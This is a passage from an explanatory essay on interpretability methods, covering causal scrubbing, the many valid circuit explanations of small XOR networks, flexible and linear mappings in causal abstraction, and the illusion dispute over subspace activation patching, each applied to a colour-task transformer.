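An interchange changes one variable and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, keeps that variable and changes everything else. Tang and colleagues list it under related work but don't apply it.

The researcher states which feature $V$ of the input each activation depends on. The test then replaces the activation on episode $x$ with the one from a random episode $x'$ that has the same value of the feature:

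$$h(x) \leftarrow h(x'), \qquad x' \sim \mathcal{D} \;\text{ given }\; V(x') = V(x).$$

Causal scrubbing tests whether an activation matters only through a variable $V$ by replacing it with the activation from another input that has the same value of $V$. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. The full procedure repeats this for the inputs of each activation, back to the prompt. It is more demanding than the test of a set of paths by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, because the hypothesis must specify what each path carries as well as which paths matter.

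According to the proposed algorithm, the Output Head's query at the start marker depends only on the first place that the function calls for, which is the third place in the running episode. We could test this by replacing the query with one from any other episode whose function calls for its third place first, even if the symbols, colours and position of the definition differ. The answer should still begin with blue. If accuracy fell, the query would have to carry something else that the model needs. We could test the subtraction hypothesis in the same way, since replacing positions 19 and 18 with 35 and 34 from another episode should make no difference.

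Scrubbing can detect when a hypothesis leaves out something important, but not when it includes too much. For example, the hypothesis that the query depends on the entire prompt passes automatically, because the only replacement it allows is the same prompt. Interchange tests help because they require a specific change in the answer.

### Many explanations for one small network

Several explanations may pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

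Running every possible sub-network on its own identified 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. A search for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates then found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A neuron's activations can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two true-or-false inputs, so its value is 0 when both are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. It computes OR if we count every value above 0.5 as true, and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Both interpretations fit its activations perfectly, and our choice affects how we have to interpret the neurons after it.

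Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a", which have different intermediate steps. They chose two formulas and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both formulas fitted perfectly, with 159 mappings onto the neurons in total.

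As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

These counts probably overstate the problem for the colour model. Méloux and colleagues accepted any sub-network that computed XOR, so two circuits could differ only in an idle neuron, and tests of completeness and minimality would presumably remove many. XOR also has only four input combinations, which puts few constraints on an explanation. When the researchers trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, at least up to four gates, and the colour task is much more demanding than that. But the colour model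 is far larger, and Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

One response they discuss is that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what the network does and lets us control it, even if other explanations do the same. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity didn't single one out, and they doubt that an entirely different account should be rejected for using one more neuron. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out, and in combining several kinds of test.

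For the colour model, the pragmatic response is enough for redirecting the Output Head, which requires knowing that the head matches places but not how the model computed them. Predicting what happens with a longer function or a definition in an unfamiliar position does require knowing how the model computed the places, because subtraction and a memorized table lead to different predictions there.

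### When the mapping does the work

Sutter and colleagues raise a more general objection. They prove that if we allow any reversible mapping between activations and variables, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output, and that the network has enough suitably ordered neurons to hold the algorithm's variables.

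The mapping can act as a lookup table. Since every input has its own activation, the mapping can convert each activation into a pair consisting of the value the algorithm gives its variable and a label that identifies the input. An interchange replaces the value in this pair. If no real input has the resulting pair, the mapping can translate it back into any activation that makes the network produce the right answer, so the algorithm's computation happens in the mapping.

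Their experiments found such mappings in practice. They tested an algorithm for Wang and colleagues' name task on the Pythia language models, using a reversible neural network as the mapping. Interchange accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, certain variables were easy to find with linear mappings in early layers and hard to find in the third, but this difference disappeared with non-linear mappings.

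Yet a mapping that exists in theory may be impossible to learn from examples. The learned mapping failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest that generalization to new inputs should be central to such analyses. One algorithm, which copied the first vector to an intermediate variable, stayed at around 50% with every mapping they tried. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their mapping, not to missing information.

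A second safeguard is to allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a reason: if information is linearly decodable, later parts of a system can plausibly read it out easily. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear mappings also followed the model's performance during training much more closely than the accuracy of non-linear mappings did. But small recurrent networks can represent sequences non-linearly, so allowing only linear mappings may miss real mechanisms. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled solution yet.

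Linear mappings can mislead as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained mappings on a relation that no competent English model should use, in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one. Even a nearly rigid linear mapping, which could stretch and skew only two dimensions, yielded a "feature" in Pythia 1B through which the subject's gender controlled the verb's number. The mapping had joined two unrelated directions, one that separates men from women and one that changes the verb's number.

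Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in a more plausible case, the carried one in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B correctly adds 27 and 64 to get 91. Inserting the supposed carry variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. The same kind of mapping reliably produced such changes on new sums. But removing the two dimensions from the model lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random ones. The model therefore hardly needs them for addition, though they acknowledge that other components might compensate. Since the mapping worked on sums it hadn't seen, testing on new inputs isn't enough if those inputs resemble the training data.

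The colour study avoids most of this problem because Tang and colleagues didn't train a mapping. Their position swap exchanged vectors that the architecture adds to the tokens, and the interchange tests described above would replace whole head outputs, so neither involves a mapping that could solve the task itself. Flexible mappings would become a concern if someone searched the residual stream for a direction that represents "third".

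### The dispute over subspace patching

A whole activation contains many kinds of information, so researchers often patch only one direction or a small subspace of it. Makelov and colleagues argued that such patching can create an illusion. The later paper by Sutter and colleagues summarizes Makelov's argument and a reply by Wu and colleagues (not the group that studied the name task).

The illusion needs one direction that distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction that doesn't distinguish the inputs but would change the output if activated. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and later components use only the second. In normal runs, the activation is $(-1, 0)$ for one kind of input and $(1, 0)$ for the other. Replacing the whole activation with one from the other kind of input has no effect on the output, because the second coordinate stays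 at 0.

Now patch only the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by $(2, 0)$, whose component along $v$ is $(1, 1)$, so the patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate changes from 0 to 1, and the output changes with it. The model appears to store the difference between the inputs along the diagonal and use it, although it never does so in a normal run.

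Wu and colleagues replied that a patch can include a coordinate that later components ignore without being misleading. Suppose the model writes a feature along the diagonal, as $(-1, -1)$ or $(1, 1)$, and later components again read only the second coordinate. The first coordinate still doesn't affect the output, but the diagonal is the correct direction for the feature, and patching along it turns one normal activation into another. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that such an explanation remains useful because it allows prediction and control.

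Both sides have a point. The example suggests that we can tell a real feature from an illusory one by comparing the partial patch with a replacement of the whole activation. Both change the output if the feature is real, but only the partial patch does if it is illusory. This check wouldn't catch every parasite feature, because the direction that changes the output may also be active in normal runs.

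The original objection doesn't apply to the position swap at the point where Tang and colleagues made the swap. The edit doesn't activate a dormant direction there, because the vector for A plus the vector for the third position occurs normally whenever A is third in the question.

Edits further along the circuit would need more care. The principal components that separate "first" from "third" at the colour tokens distinguish inputs, but the Output Head's keys may use different directions. If moving blue from "third" to "first" along these components shifted the head's attention, a researcher should compare the result with that of replacing the whole key with one from an episode where blue's symbol comes first. If only the partial edit shifted the attention, the shift would probably be an artefact of the edit.
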